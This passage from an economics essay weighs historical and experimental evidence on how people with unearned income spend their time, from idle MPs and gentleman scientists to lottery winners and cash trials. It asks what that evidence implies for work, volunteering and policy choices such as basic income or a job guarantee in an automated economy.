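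Some MPs did almost nothing. According to Alistair Lexden's website, John Erle-Drax, who represented Wareham for 33 years in the nineteenth century, usually came to Parliament for one evening per session. Another MP of the period didn't say a word in 16 years. People still tell these stories because they are funny, so they are a poor guide to the average MP.

Many MPs stayed silent even after they began to receive a salary. According to *Talkers and Walkers*, a 1922 newspaper article, 231 members made no speech in the main session of 1921. That was 36 percent of the House, excluding the 73 Sinn Féin members who refused to take their seats. The unpaid gentlemen who served earlier may have been no lazier than paid MPs.

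The evidence is clearer on what MPs gained than on how much they worked. A Parliament of landowners passed the Corn Laws, which kept out cheap foreign grain until 1846 and so held up rents. In an election address, Erle-Drax mentioned, apparently as a complaint, a rumour that people who owed him their living were being urged to vote according to their conscience. A seat gave a landowner influence over laws that affected his own income, which was reason enough to want one even without a salary.

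Accountability to voters may have made MPs work harder. *Suffrage Expansion and Legislative Behavior in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives reasons to expect that each extension of the vote, starting with the reform of 1832, made MPs more active. If so, wealth and free time were not enough to make them work.

### Gentleman scientists and the missing denominator

Neither Charles Darwin nor Henry Cavendish, the chemist who identified hydrogen and measured the density of the Earth, had to earn a living. These examples don't show how many rich people did any science, so they are weak evidence that people who are free from work will make discoveries.

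Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, surveyed leading scientists for *English Men of Science* (1874) and sorted them by family background. Some men fitted two categories, so he ended up with 107 entries:

| Family background | Entries |
|---|---|
| Bankers, merchants and manufacturers | 43 |
| Law, medicine, clergy, teaching and similar | 34 |
| Armed forces and civil service | 18 |
| Noblemen and private gentlemen | 9 |
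| Farmers and others | 3 |

Only 8 percent of the entries in Galton's survey of scientists came from the leisured class. The share of scientists who lived on private means was surely higher, because some sons of working fathers also lived on family money. Darwin, a doctor's son, did so, and Galton, a banker's son, gave up his medical training after inheriting. The survey doesn't show how many others did the same, because it recorded the family's occupation rather than how the son supported himself.

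The question that matters for life without work runs the other way, and it needs a count of all the rich:

share of the wealthy who did research = (number of researchers × share of them who were wealthy) / number of wealthy people

Suppose a country had 500 notable researchers, half of them wealthy, and 25,000 wealthy men in all. Then 250 of the 25,000, or 1 percent, did notable research. If the other 250 researchers came from 5 million men without private means, only 0.005 percent of those men did. A wealthy man would have been 200 times as likely to become a notable researcher, but 99 percent of wealthy men would still not have become one.

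These sources don't allow an exact figure for England, but the share of noblemen and private gentlemen who did research was probably small. Galton's survey had nine entries for them in the whole country, while the lists of magistrates for Norfolk and Somerset alone held 691 names in 1830. Even if his survey missed nine out of ten researchers from such families, there would have been only about 90 in a class with thousands of members.

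Galton also observed that scientists who had begun with money and position were as able as those who had risen by their own efforts. But his survey covered only scientists, leaving out heirs who spent their lives on leisure such as fox hunting, so the comparison can't show whether wealth spoils people.

Cavendish's life suggests that some rich men did research partly to earn the respect of other scientists. *Cavendish and Grey Family Trees* lists all his grandparents as dukes and duchesses, but he spent his time mainly with scientific colleagues, who respected careful experiments more than displays of wealth. Veblen's competition for status may have been at work here too, with more useful results.

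### Greek and Roman benefactors

In Greek and Roman cities, the rich were expected by custom to pay for public life, including temples, festivals, games, banquets, and handouts of food or money. Historians call this *euergetism*, from the Greek word for benefactor, and recent scholarship treats it as an exchange. In return, the city gave donors public honours, usually an inscription recording the gift and often a statue.

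Public giving in the eastern Roman provinces peaked in the first two centuries AD. Zuiderhoek (2009), in *The politics of public generosity*, attributes this to social and political tension within the cities, and argues that a few rich families were encouraged to give because their growing wealth and power strained the idea of the city as a community of citizens. In this account, neither charity nor economics was the main reason for the gifts, though historians often used to explain the peak by saying that the cities were short of money.

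*Benefactors of public dining in western cities* reports that in the western half of the empire, people in Italy and the Mediterranean provinces also expected wealthy citizens to make gifts to the community. Some gifts were close to a tax, because men who held city office had to contribute. The ILO excludes compulsory work from its definition of volunteering, and under a similar rule some of these payments would not count as donations.

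The ancient evidence shows that a strong custom can lead rich people to give away large sums when no law requires it. But this evidence has the same missing denominator. Cities put up inscriptions to donors and not to rich people who kept their money, so historians can't count the people who gave nothing. Donors also gave mostly money, which takes little of a rich person's time, and they often chose games and banquets that would please a crowd. A city that wanted a drain or a school depended on a rich family wanting its name on one.

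### What inheritance does to work

Carnegie's claim that a fortune weakens an heir's will to work can be tested, because tax records show what heirs earned before and after a bequest. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, in *The Carnegie conjecture* (1993), found that a single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. They found weaker evidence that heirs who kept working also worked less.

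The practical importance of a ratio of four depends on how many people stop working anyway. If 5 in 100 people with small inheritances stopped, 20 in 100 with large ones would stop and 80 would keep working. At a return of 4 percent, $150,000 yields $6,000 a year, so few people could live on it alone. Those who stopped probably also had savings or a pension available.

A later study, Joulfaian's *Inheritance and Saving*, linked estate tax records to the heirs' income tax records and again found that large inheritances reduced the share of heirs in the labour force. Within two years, the heirs' wealth had grown by less than they had inherited. Some of the difference could be gifts to charity or relatives, and some could be ordinary spending.

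People who leave a job don't always stop working. IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply* notes that an inheritance can pay for a new business, so an estate tax might discourage some people from starting one. An heir who quits an office job to open a bakery is still working, and so would be a poor example of Carnegie's point.

The timing also makes inheritances harder to interpret than lottery prizes. Many people inherit when a parent dies, often in middle age or later, after caring for that parent. Grief, exhaustion and the approach of retirement could lead them to stop work. And heirs who expected the money may have cut back on work before it came.

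*Inheritance Taxation and Wealth Effects on the Labor Supply of Heirs* uses a model of the German economy in which people work more if they expect to inherit less, including people who end up inheriting nothing. For every euro raised by a tax on bequests, the government collects another 9 cents in tax on the extra earnings. At an illustrative tax rate of 40 percent on additional earnings, those 9 cents imply about 22 cents of extra earnings. This is broadly in line with the evidence on lotteries, but it isn't independent support, because the model relies on existing estimates of how wealth affects work.

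Carnegie was therefore partly right. Large inheritances lead some people to stop working, but the evidence doesn't show that they generally ruin heirs. These studies also measure only paid work, so an heir who left a bank to run a hospice without pay would count as evidence for Carnegie's view.

### How millionaires spend their time now

The best recent evidence on unpaid activity among the rich comes from the Netherlands. *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires*, by Smeets, Whillans and colleagues, compared wealthy people with the general population in two studies, one of 863 wealthy people and 1,232 others, and one of 690 wealthy people and 306 others. The wealthy spent as much time working as everyone else.

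Millionaires differed in how they used their free time, spending more of it on active leisure, such as exercise and volunteering, and less on passive leisure, such as television. This doesn't seem to fit Veblen's picture of a class that finds useful activity shameful, though he might have counted charity boards and golf as the kind of leisure he meant.

The result is weaker evidence about volunteering than it may seem, because exercise and volunteering fall into the same category. An extra hour of tennis raises the total as much as an extra hour at a food bank. The wealthy may also be healthier or better educated, and healthier and better-educated people volunteer more regardless of wealth. The Netherlands is one of the countries where older people volunteer most and where retirement increases volunteering, so rich people elsewhere may behave differently.

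Smeets and colleagues also studied millionaires in general, not heirs specifically. Many people get rich because they like to work, and they are likely to keep working afterward. Someone who inherits a fortune at 20 has not been selected for liking work. Studies have so far measured how the rich spend their time and how much heirs work, so it would take a study of how heirs spend their time to show what they do for others.

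### The people who made the service possible

Landed magistrates had time for public business because other people worked for them. Tenants grew the crops that paid their rent, and servants cooked the magistrates' meals and looked after their horses. The magistrates chose to spend their free time on the bench, but they had that time partly because of this labour. The same is true of ancient benefactors whose slaves worked their land. A magistrate who cooked and farmed for himself might have volunteered no more than a busy tenant did.

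His wife's work is mostly missing from the figures above, because only men could be magistrates or MPs. Veblen thought women of the leisure class were more active and persistent in charity than men, except where it required large sums, since they depended on their husbands for money. Custom kept them out of business and the professions, and he argued that they put the energy they couldn't use there into temperance campaigns, prison reform, education and similar causes. He gave no numbers for this either. If he was right, women did much of the landed class's unpaid work, though they held no office and received less public credit.

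Veblen doubted how much good that work did. He thought well-off reformers spent much of their effort teaching the poor upper-class manners, and that donors to hospitals and orphanages spent too much on imposing buildings. An inspector might make similar complaints about a modern charity, but Veblen offered mostly ridicule as evidence. He also listed campaigns for schools and better prisons, which are hard to dismiss as display.

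The landed class also prepared its sons for public life. A boy who grew up in a magistrate's house learned that someone in the family would probably serve as a magistrate, and the neighbours assumed it too. Lottery winners and newly retired people get money or time without that upbringing. Yet many of the men the Crown appointed as magistrates never heard a case, despite their upbringing, income and prestige.

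## Whether the findings carry over to an automated economy

The English gentry lived without earning in a country where nearly everyone else worked. Lottery winners and people in cash trials also lived among mostly working people, and even retirees had children and doctors who worked. If machines did most jobs, several of these conditions would change at once.

| | Could they get paid work? | Could they live on the money? | How long would it last? | Were the people around them free too? |
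|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | yes | rarely | depended on the prize | no |
| Recipients in the American and German trials | yes | not comfortably | three years | no |
| Mincome families in Dauphin | yes | frugally | about three years | some |
| Retirees | sometimes | usually | for life | many of their own age |
| Unemployed people | with difficulty | rarely | often a limited time | few |
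| Landed gentlemen | yes, but it could cost them standing | yes | for life | other gentlemen |
| People in an automated economy | perhaps, for less pay | depends on policy | depends on policy | yes |

Each mismatch can make the evidence too hopeful or too gloomy, and the answer is sometimes different for paid work and for prosocial contribution.

### If wages fall

Wages stayed much the same in the lottery studies and recent cash trials, so those studies measured little besides an income effect. If automation cuts wages, people also lose less pay for each hour they take off, and this substitution effect reduces work further.

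Ruth, the invented worker introduced at the start, cut her week from 40 hours to 36 when a fund began to pay her $10,000 a year. Suppose her wage then falls from $20 an hour to $10 while the fund's payment stays the same. At her current hours, she would be $18,000 a year poorer. If her marginal propensity to earn is still −0.4 and her substitution response is 0.3, her total response to the wage is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. She would therefore work nearly 39 hours a week, which makes up a little of the loss.

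Now suppose the fund shares out what the machines earn and raises her payment by that $18,000. She could keep her 36 hours and spend exactly as much as before. Only the substitution effect is left, and roughly

hours = 36 × (new wage / old wage)^0.3

| Hourly wage | Yearly payment | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10,000 | 36 |
| $10 | $28,000 | 29 |
| $5 | $37,000 | 24 |

At $5 an hour, Ruth gives up three times as many additional hours as she did for the original payment. She earns about $119 a week, and after bus fares and lunches she might well stop working altogether. A different substitution response would change these figures, but low pay combined with a generous payment would still reduce work by more than the income effect alone. So if wages fall, the lottery and cash studies overestimate how many people would stay in their jobs.

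An hour of volunteering at the food bank now costs Ruth $5 in lost pay instead of $20, but the same is true of an hour of television. If she gave 2 percent of her 12 extra free hours to volunteering, as in the most generous reading of the retirement studies, that would be about 15 minutes a week.

Economists disagree about whether wages will fall. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), they fall if AI can simply replace workers and rise if it makes the remaining human work more valuable, but in both cases a larger share of income goes to the owners of machines. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) assumes that people who lose their jobs compete for the remaining ones and push pay down. It cites Blanchflower and Oswald, who found in more than a dozen countries that wages were lower where unemployment was higher. Lower wages would slow automation, because firms would save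 less by replacing people.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic. They estimate that further automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and that labour's falling share of output accounted for 16 percent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their evidence comes from economies that still needed many workers, so it may not hold for an economy that needs few.

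*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all useful work. Wages stay above zero because computing power is still scarce, so a worker is worth the computing power an employer saves by hiring them. If replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's time takes $30 of computing, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than $30 an hour.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before. Workers could always withdraw together to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the market must pay them at least that much in total. He acknowledges that the argument fails if they would have to compete with the machines for other scarce resources. It also doesn't guarantee any particular worker's wage, because a skill can suddenly lose much of its value when machines become able to do the last task that only its holders could do.

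In this model labour's share of income falls towards zero, because wages level off while income from computing keeps growing. So the evidence could be misleading even if Ruth's wage never fell. Suppose she still earned $20 an hour but had an unearned income of $200,000 a year. A lottery prize of $5 million would provide roughly that income for a 44-year-old, and very few people in the lottery studies won a prize close to that size.

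### If the money lasts and is enough to live on

People who know their payments will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs. The cash trials therefore probably understate how many people would leave work if the payments were permanent. The effect of larger payments is harder to judge. Among American lottery winners, each extra dollar had less effect on work as prizes grew. But there may also be an income at which people can afford to leave work entirely, and trials that paid $1,000 a month don't show what that income is.

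Short trials are more likely to underestimate than overestimate prosocial contribution. Some groups of retirees seemed to start volunteering only after three years or more, and Kenyan villagers did better when they expected the payments to last. Someone with a lasting income can train as a volunteer paramedic or agree to run a youth club, but either would be rash for someone whose payments will soon stop.

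### Work that nobody needs

Restrepo ends his chapter by discussing the loss of purpose. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes "we would not be missed." Most of the volunteers in the studies so far had reason to think they would be missed, because the choir needed a treasurer or the food bank was short of helpers.

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, tested how people respond to seeing their work undone. They paid 40 male Harvard students to build Lego robots, for a fee that shrank with each one. Half the students saw their finished robots collect on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each robot apart while the student built the next. The task and the pay were identical, but students in the first group built 10.6 robots on average and those in the second built 7.2.

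This is a small experiment on an unusual group, and watching someone dismantle your robot is more insulting than knowing that a machine could have built it. The students also still did two thirds as much, perhaps because they were paid, an incentive that volunteers don't have.

Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, studied a situation closer to that of a volunteer whom a machine could replace. They surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Participants rated three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told some participants that a human professional had written them and others that an AI had. At the end, the researchers invited everyone to write their own slogan.

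Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* found that about 26 percent of participants wrote a slogan of their own. Crediting the slogans to AI lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13 percent, mostly because of the Dutch participants. It also made the task feel slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations.

People who thought AI had written the slogans also rated them as worse. If they had cared only about the campaign, this would have given them more reason to help, but fewer did. So they don't seem to have held back because they thought AI would do better, and the experiment can't show how much further participation would fall if people believed AI was better. Nikolova and colleagues also mention a study by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label increased effort, though on a reading task rather than a creative one. These experiments suggest that the evidence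 from ordinary volunteering is somewhat too optimistic, but most people who would have helped still do.

### When machines answer first

People may also give less when somebody else already provides. Once a machine feeds the hungry, someone who cares only that they get fed has no reason to cook for them, but someone who also enjoys giving still does. The economist James Andreoni called this second motive "warm glow".

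Programmers answer strangers' questions without pay on the website Stack Overflow. It is a useful test because ChatGPT has been able to answer many of those questions since November 2022. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used an AI model to grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 percent before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. Activity on the site also fell sharply, although it had already been declining for years.

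Volunteers on Stack Overflow can help only when someone asks a question, so they may be as willing as ever but have fewer people to help. Easy questions are the ones newcomers can answer, and losing them may also remove the first step toward becoming a regular helper.

*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, completed weeks before ChatGPT appeared, on whether upvotes lead people who ask questions to answer other people's. The researchers followed 22,856 people who had just posted a question and gave some of them, chosen at random, one or two anonymous upvotes. Within four weeks, 18.4 percent of those with upvotes had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3 percent of the rest. A second upvote had no additional effect, and the effect on answering was still there after twelve weeks.

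Much of that effect seems to have come from other people's help rather than from the compliment of an upvote. An upvote made a question more visible and so more likely to be answered by another user, and people who had received an answer became more likely to help others. A programmer who gets the answer from a chatbot hasn't been helped by another person. It is unclear whether people feel any urge to pass on help from a machine, but the urge seems unlikely to be as strong.

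Research that both Han and colleagues and Wachs and colleagues cite found no comparable drop after ChatGPT in programming communities on Reddit, where members have closer social ties. The evidence on Wikipedia is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost readers compared with other articles, but its results on edits were inconclusive. Help therefore seems more vulnerable when strangers exchange it for the sake of the answer than when people also come for the company. Studies from before 2022 give too hopeful a picture of help between strangers.

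### Motivation among people who work with AI

People in an automated economy would also have AI systems to plan and carry out whatever they chose to do. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, asked 470 people to reflect on their past year. Some then wrote three personal goals, while others received three that a language model had drafted from their reflections. The model's goals were more specific and better organised, but people felt less ownership of them. Two weeks later, 73 percent of those who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47 percent of those given the model's goals. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their abilities.

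An assistant that matches people to charities might have the same problem. It could find people a better match than they would find themselves, but they could be less likely to turn up.

AI help may also make people give up sooner once it is gone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In one, some participants used an AI assistant while solving twelve fraction problems, and then everyone tried three more without it. Those who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of the last three and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

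The rules for excluding weak participants may have exaggerated that gap, because people who couldn't do fractions could pass with the AI's help. With a fairer test in the next experiment, the gap in problems solved shrank to 71 versus 77 percent, and the difference in skipping could have been chance. The people who gave up more were mainly those who had asked the AI for the answers, and they may have been less motivated anyway. In an automated economy, people also wouldn't usually lose access to the machines after fifteen minutes. The results matter most for activities that people want to do themselves, because losing patience with those means giving them up.

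What people do with AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports these losses from an experiment with 269 people and a survey of 270, and found that they were smaller when people collaborated actively with the AI. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports a similar pattern among writers, who could be less satisfied and produce worse work when they had a passive role in the early creative stage. Someone whom AI teaches to write still does the writing, and students often become more motivated when AI helps them learn, according to several studies described in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*.

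The jobs that remain could also become less worth keeping. Ranjit, Swayamdipta and Zhou (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked workers and developers to rate 171 tasks and used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131. Tasks that workers associated with happiness or a sense of agency appeared to be more exposed to AI than others. But exposed tasks won't necessarily be automated, and most of the ratings came from models. Population surveys that Nikolova and colleagues review have so far found little connection between AI and job satisfaction. Still, lottery winners who kept their jobs may be too hopeful a guide, because their jobs included pleasant tasks that AI might take over.

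### Chess after the machines won

Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer than almost anyone. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the best programs have since become far too strong for any human, but people still play. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) reports that the largest chess website grew from 100 million to 250 million members in a few years. Many of those accounts must be dormant, so the number of games is a better measure. Members played 23 million games on 17 February 2026, not counting games against computers, according to *State of Chess* (2026).

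People also still care who the best human is. Chess.com reports that chess boomed in India in 2024, when Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest world champion in history, although a chess program running on a phone could have beaten him.

Chess is a favourable case because its value is in playing against somebody rather than in the moves themselves, and stronger machines don't change that. Visiting a lonely neighbour or coaching a children's team is probably similar. Picking up litter or translating leaflets is more like answering questions on Stack Overflow, because most people want the result and don't mind who produces it.

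Chess players donate money as well as play, even though machines play better than they do. Lichess, a free chess site that relies on volunteers and donations, received over $80,000 in December 2025, the most it had ever received in a month. The sum is modest, but people gave it so that strangers could play for free.

### When everybody is free at once

In Dauphin, people seemed a little more willing to leave their jobs when their neighbours could too, and unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy where unemployment was common. If everyone could stop working at once, studies of isolated lottery winners and cash recipients would overestimate how many people would keep working, and studies of the unemployed would overestimate how ashamed the rest would feel.

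An automated economy could increase or reduce prosocial contribution. People often volunteer because a colleague asks them, and without workplaces fewer would be asked this way. But people would also have more free time in common. Young and Lim (2014), in *Time as a Network Good*, used surveys of more than half a million people and found that the unemployed feel better at weekends by about as much as workers do. An unemployed person has no more free time on Saturday than on Tuesday, so the improvement must come largely from other people being free.

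When several people gain free time, the time they have free together can grow much faster than the time each has alone. Suppose a food bank needs four friends on a Tuesday morning, and each is free on one weekday in five. If their free days are unrelated, the chance that all four can come is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or about one Tuesday in 600. If each is free on four weekdays in five, the chance is 0.8⁴ = 0.41, which is 256 times as high, though each friend has only four times as much free time. Real friends arrange their days off to match, so the true gain would be much smaller. Still, studies in which only one person gains free time probably underestimate what people could do together.

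Some evidence comes from whole countries that gained free time, and it is less encouraging. Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh, in *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time*, used time diaries from Japan around 1990 and Korea in the early 2000s, when the law made long working weeks more expensive for employers. Average working hours fell in both countries, and all the freed time went to leisure and personal care. Some researchers count volunteering as leisure, so volunteering may have risen slightly, but there is no sign of a large rise. However, people in both countries still had jobs and worked most of their previous hours.

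People probably didn't need new customs for a few free hours, but they might for a life without jobs. Such customs can form, as they did when pension laws made retirement a respected status. Keynes also expected people's duties to each other to change, but that would require everyone to be free from want. Even the villagers of Marienthal, who lost their work together, were far from free from want.

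## Which policies fit the evidence

Pension laws helped make it respectable for a healthy 70-year-old to live without a job. An automated economy would need policies that do something similar for 30-year-olds, and supporters of the main proposals disagree about what those people would want. Supporters of a universal basic income, which is regular cash paid to every member of a community without a means test or work requirement, expect people to find good uses for their freedom, while supporters of a job guarantee expect many people to need a role that somebody else has organised.

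A participation income falls between the two. It pays regular cash to people who do something socially useful, such as care, study, volunteering or paid work. Civic service is a period of organised work for the public in return for a stipend or an honour. Other proposals would shorten the working week or pay everyone a dividend from publicly owned capital.

### What each proposal needs people to do

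| Policy | People would have to... | Evidence for | Evidence against | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | find worthwhile things to do without an offer or an obligation | German recipients kept their jobs, saw friends more and gave more money away | American recipients used their freed time mostly for leisure, with no detectable rise in volunteering | a lifelong payment that covers living costs, for everyone at once |
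| Negative income tax | keep working because an extra hour always pays something | single parents on welfare in Denver and Manitoba worked more | Manitoba couples worked about 5 hours a week less between them | any version in an economy where wages are falling |
| Participation income | do useful things when their income depends on it, without coming to resent them | retirees volunteer more where volunteering is common | people acted less often on goals that an AI had drafted for them | the condition itself, which none of the cash trials imposed |
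| Job guarantee | want a role as well as money | nearly everyone offered a job in Marienthal took it, and refugees gained more from work than from equal cash | German recipients felt better for years on cash alone | equal cash for the same kind of people in a rich country, and jobs that machines could do |
| Shorter working hours | want to keep a job but spend less time on it | Swedish lottery winners mostly cut their hours instead of quitting | in Japan and Korea, the freed time went to leisure and personal care | whether a day off in common increases volunteering |
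| Dividends from public capital | keep contributing though they own a share, and go on supporting the fund | Alaska's dividend left the share of people with jobs unchanged | lottery winners became more hostile to taxes on wealth | a dividend large enough to live on |
| Civic service | give regular time in return for a stipend or an honour | refugees turned down cash to do unpaid work | at least half the magistrates appointed in Somerset and Norfolk in 1830 did no work | whether a stipend attracts new helpers or pays people who would have come anyway |

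A universal basic income and a negative income tax can leave people with exactly the same money. Suppose everyone gets $12,000 a year and pays a 40 percent tax on earnings. Someone who earns $20,000 pays $8,000 and ends up $4,000 better off. A negative income tax with a $12,000 guarantee that shrinks by 40 cents per dollar earned pays the same person

12,000 − 0.4 × 20,000 = $4,000

This is why Kasy and Lehner, in their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, say that only people with low earnings gain overall from a basic income funded by progressive income taxes.

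A basic income and a negative income tax affect work differently if taxes on company profits or capital gains fund the basic income. Under the basic income, workers keep their whole wage, and the payment has only an income effect. Under a negative income tax, someone earning $10 an hour keeps $6, so the substitution effect also discourages work. That effect would matter more if machines had already pushed wages down.

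A public fund would have to be very large to pay a dividend that replaces wages. If it earns 4 percent a year, it needs $25 of capital for each dollar it pays out annually, so a dividend of $24,000 would take $600,000 per adult. Alaska's dividend of around $1,500 would take $37,500. The Alaskan results are therefore good evidence that a small dividend does little harm to employment, but weak evidence about the effects of one that replaces wages.

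Shortening the work week from 40 hours to 32 would free 8 hours, about six times as much as the recent cash trials did. Workers would keep their colleagues, and if firms closed on the same day, they would all have that day off. But if they spent 2 percent of the freed time volunteering, which is the most generous reading of the retirement studies, each would volunteer only about 10 more minutes a week. The policy also depends on employers still needing people for the other four days.

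Civic service with a large enough stipend counts as paid work rather than volunteering. A well-paid scheme therefore adds nothing to prosocial contribution as the statistics measure it, though the people it helps still benefit. The distinction between paid work and volunteering does matter when judging the effect on motivation, because people who turn up for a stipend may stop when it ends.

### A town of 10,000 adults with a full income

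As an illustration and not a forecast, imagine a town of 10,000 adults who work and volunteer as much as the average American, or 21 hours of paid work a week and 7 minutes of volunteering a day. Together they do 210,000 hours of paid work and about 8,200 hours of volunteering a week. The town then starts paying every adult enough to live on, for life.

In the low estimate of lost work, everyone works 1.3 hours less a week, as people did in the American and German trials. In the high estimate, people respond to the payment as they would to a state pension. The share of English men who are retired jumps by 29 percentage points at the pension age, so in this estimate 2,900 adults leave 40-hour-a-week jobs.

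The low estimate for volunteering is zero, as in the American trial, which found no detectable change. The high estimate assumes that the 2,900 leavers behave like the keenest retirees and average 48 extra minutes a week, while the other 7,100 add 0.4 hours each, as the German recipients did:

2,900 × 0.8 + 7,100 × 0.4 = 5,160 hours

| Hours a week, whole town | Before | Low estimate of the change | High estimate of the change |
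|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 210,000 | −13,000 (6%) | −116,000 (55%) |
| Volunteering | 8,200 | 0 | +5,160 (63%) |

The range for paid work is wide because both estimates come from people in a different position from the town's residents. The trial recipients got too little to live on and knew the payments would stop. The English men were at an age when people expect them to retire, and a 30-year-old would probably be slower to stop working. The Manitoba families are a closer match, because they had a guarantee that a family could just about live on. Couples there worked about 2.6 fewer hours a week per adult. The same drop in the town would be 26,000 hours a week, much nearer the low estimate, although the Manitoba guarantee was also temporary. But if automation cut wages, the town could lose more hours than the high estimate.

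The high figure for volunteering depends on a German result that could be due to chance and on the assumption that each new volunteer gives four hours a week. Even with that figure, the town would lose about 22 hours of paid work for each hour of volunteering it gained. If one in eight of the lost hours had been spent caring for children, patients or old people, the town would lose 14,500 hours of care, nearly three times the extra volunteering. Volunteers could not keep the nursing home open, so the town would need machines to do that work, or better pay for the people who stayed.

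An extra 5,160 hours could still change some lives. If all of it went to 500 isolated residents, each would have more than ten hours of company a week. The benefit of the volunteering depends heavily on whether somebody organises it, and cash payments don't ensure that anyone will.

### Unconditional cash or a guaranteed job

Kasy and Lehner see basic income and job guarantees as complementary. As they define them, neither depends on work history or requires people to prove they are looking for a job or use up their savings first. Officials therefore have little to check, and receiving either one doesn't mark anyone as a failure.

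Kasy and Lehner's main argument starts from the way economists define welfare. People choose the best of the options they have, so an extra option can only help them and removing one can only hurt. A work requirement removes the option of having the money without the work. They argue that someone who would be happier working could have taken the job without the requirement. So even if work makes people happier and a requirement puts more people in work, it doesn't follow that the requirement makes people happier.

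In the same framework, when a payment rises slightly, recipients gain roughly the amount of the increase, however they respond, because they were already making the best choices they could. Any change in how much they work matters mainly because it changes the taxes they pay. In the German trial, the lost tax revenue was about €90 a month, or 7.5 percent of the €1,200 payment.

Kasy and Lehner also argue that workers have more bargaining power when they can leave for a secure income or a decent public job. They can refuse abuse and ask for better pay, which helps even those who never leave. Benefits that people get only while employed weaken that power, because losing the job means losing the benefit too.

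The best reply to the argument from choice is that people don't always pick what turns out to be good for them. The refugees in Bangladesh hadn't organised anything like the survey themselves, yet more than half were later willing to give up money to continue it. Some options, such as singing in a choir, also exist only if other people take part. This is a good objection to relying on cash alone, but it doesn't support compulsion, because offering a role adds an option, and the refugees accepted theirs without being forced.

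The argument that a basic income gives workers more bargaining power is weaker in an automated economy, because threatening to quit works when the worker is hard to replace. If a computer can do a bookkeeper's job for $30 an hour, a basic income won't push the bookkeeper's wage above $30. It would still let the bookkeeper turn down a miserable job at $12.

The two policies compete most directly for public money. The Marienthal guarantee cost the public sector about €220 per participant a month after subtracting saved benefits, taxes and the social enterprise's income, according to Kasy and Lehner. The German payment cost €1,200 a month plus the €90 in lost revenue, nearly six times as much. The comparison favors the job guarantee because its participants were already drawing benefits that their wages replaced. If most adults had no job, guaranteeing them one would mean paying a full wage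 and hiring supervisors.

The prospect of a guaranteed job did not stop people in Marienthal from looking for work. During the nine months it took to qualify, they left short-term unemployment faster than people in comparable towns. The guaranteed jobs did not displace ordinary ones either. Total employment rose by about 555 days per eligible person, partly through unsubsidised jobs and self-employment. But a programme for 112 people is too small to affect a regional economy much, so we can't conclude much from it about displacement under a national scheme.

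A job guarantee also needs enough work that is worth doing. Students built fewer robots when someone took each one apart in front of them, and participants who suspect that their jobs exist only to keep them busy may also lose motivation. Work on gardens, visits and village archives seems less likely to raise that suspicion than office work that software could do quickly. Nobody knows how many worthwhile jobs a country could supply.

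A government that offered both policies would have to decide whether people in the guaranteed job keep their basic income, a question that did not arise in either trial. Suppose everyone gets a basic income of €1,200 a month, and a guaranteed job pays €1,500 for 130 hours. If the wage replaces the basic income, the job adds €300, or about €2.30 an hour. If people keep both, it adds about €11.50 an hour. Jahoda thought that people left the house because they needed to earn, so she would have expected few to take the job for €2.30 an hour. The refugees' willingness to work for nothing suggests that some would, but that was one week in a camp with little else to do.

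### Whether to require a contribution

Some economists and philosophers reject unconditional payments because they think people who can contribute should. The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income in 1996, partly because he doubted that voters would accept payments to people who did nothing. Qualifying activities included paid work, approved study, care and approved voluntary work, with exemptions for people who were ill or retired. The political theorist Stuart White appeals to reciprocity in *The Civic Minimum* (2003), arguing that someone who willingly shares in what other people produce owes them something in return, at least in a reasonably fair society.

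The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gave the best-known answer in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), whose title refers to John Rawls's remark that people who surf all day must find a way to support themselves. Van Parijs argued that much of a country's income comes from things nobody alive has earned, such as natural resources and inherited technology. He also argued that good jobs are scarce, so people who hold them have an advantage that others give up. He concluded that a surfer who lives on an equal share of all this takes nothing that belongs to the workers.

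Automation strengthens his case, because if machines grow the food, the surfer isn't living off a farm worker's labour. Even so, lonely people would still want human visitors, and during the transition the nurses and plumbers who still had jobs would be supporting everyone else. A defender of reciprocity can argue that the surfer owes these people some time. But someone who surfs while living on an inheritance should owe them the same, and a condition attached to a public payment binds only the people who depend on that payment.

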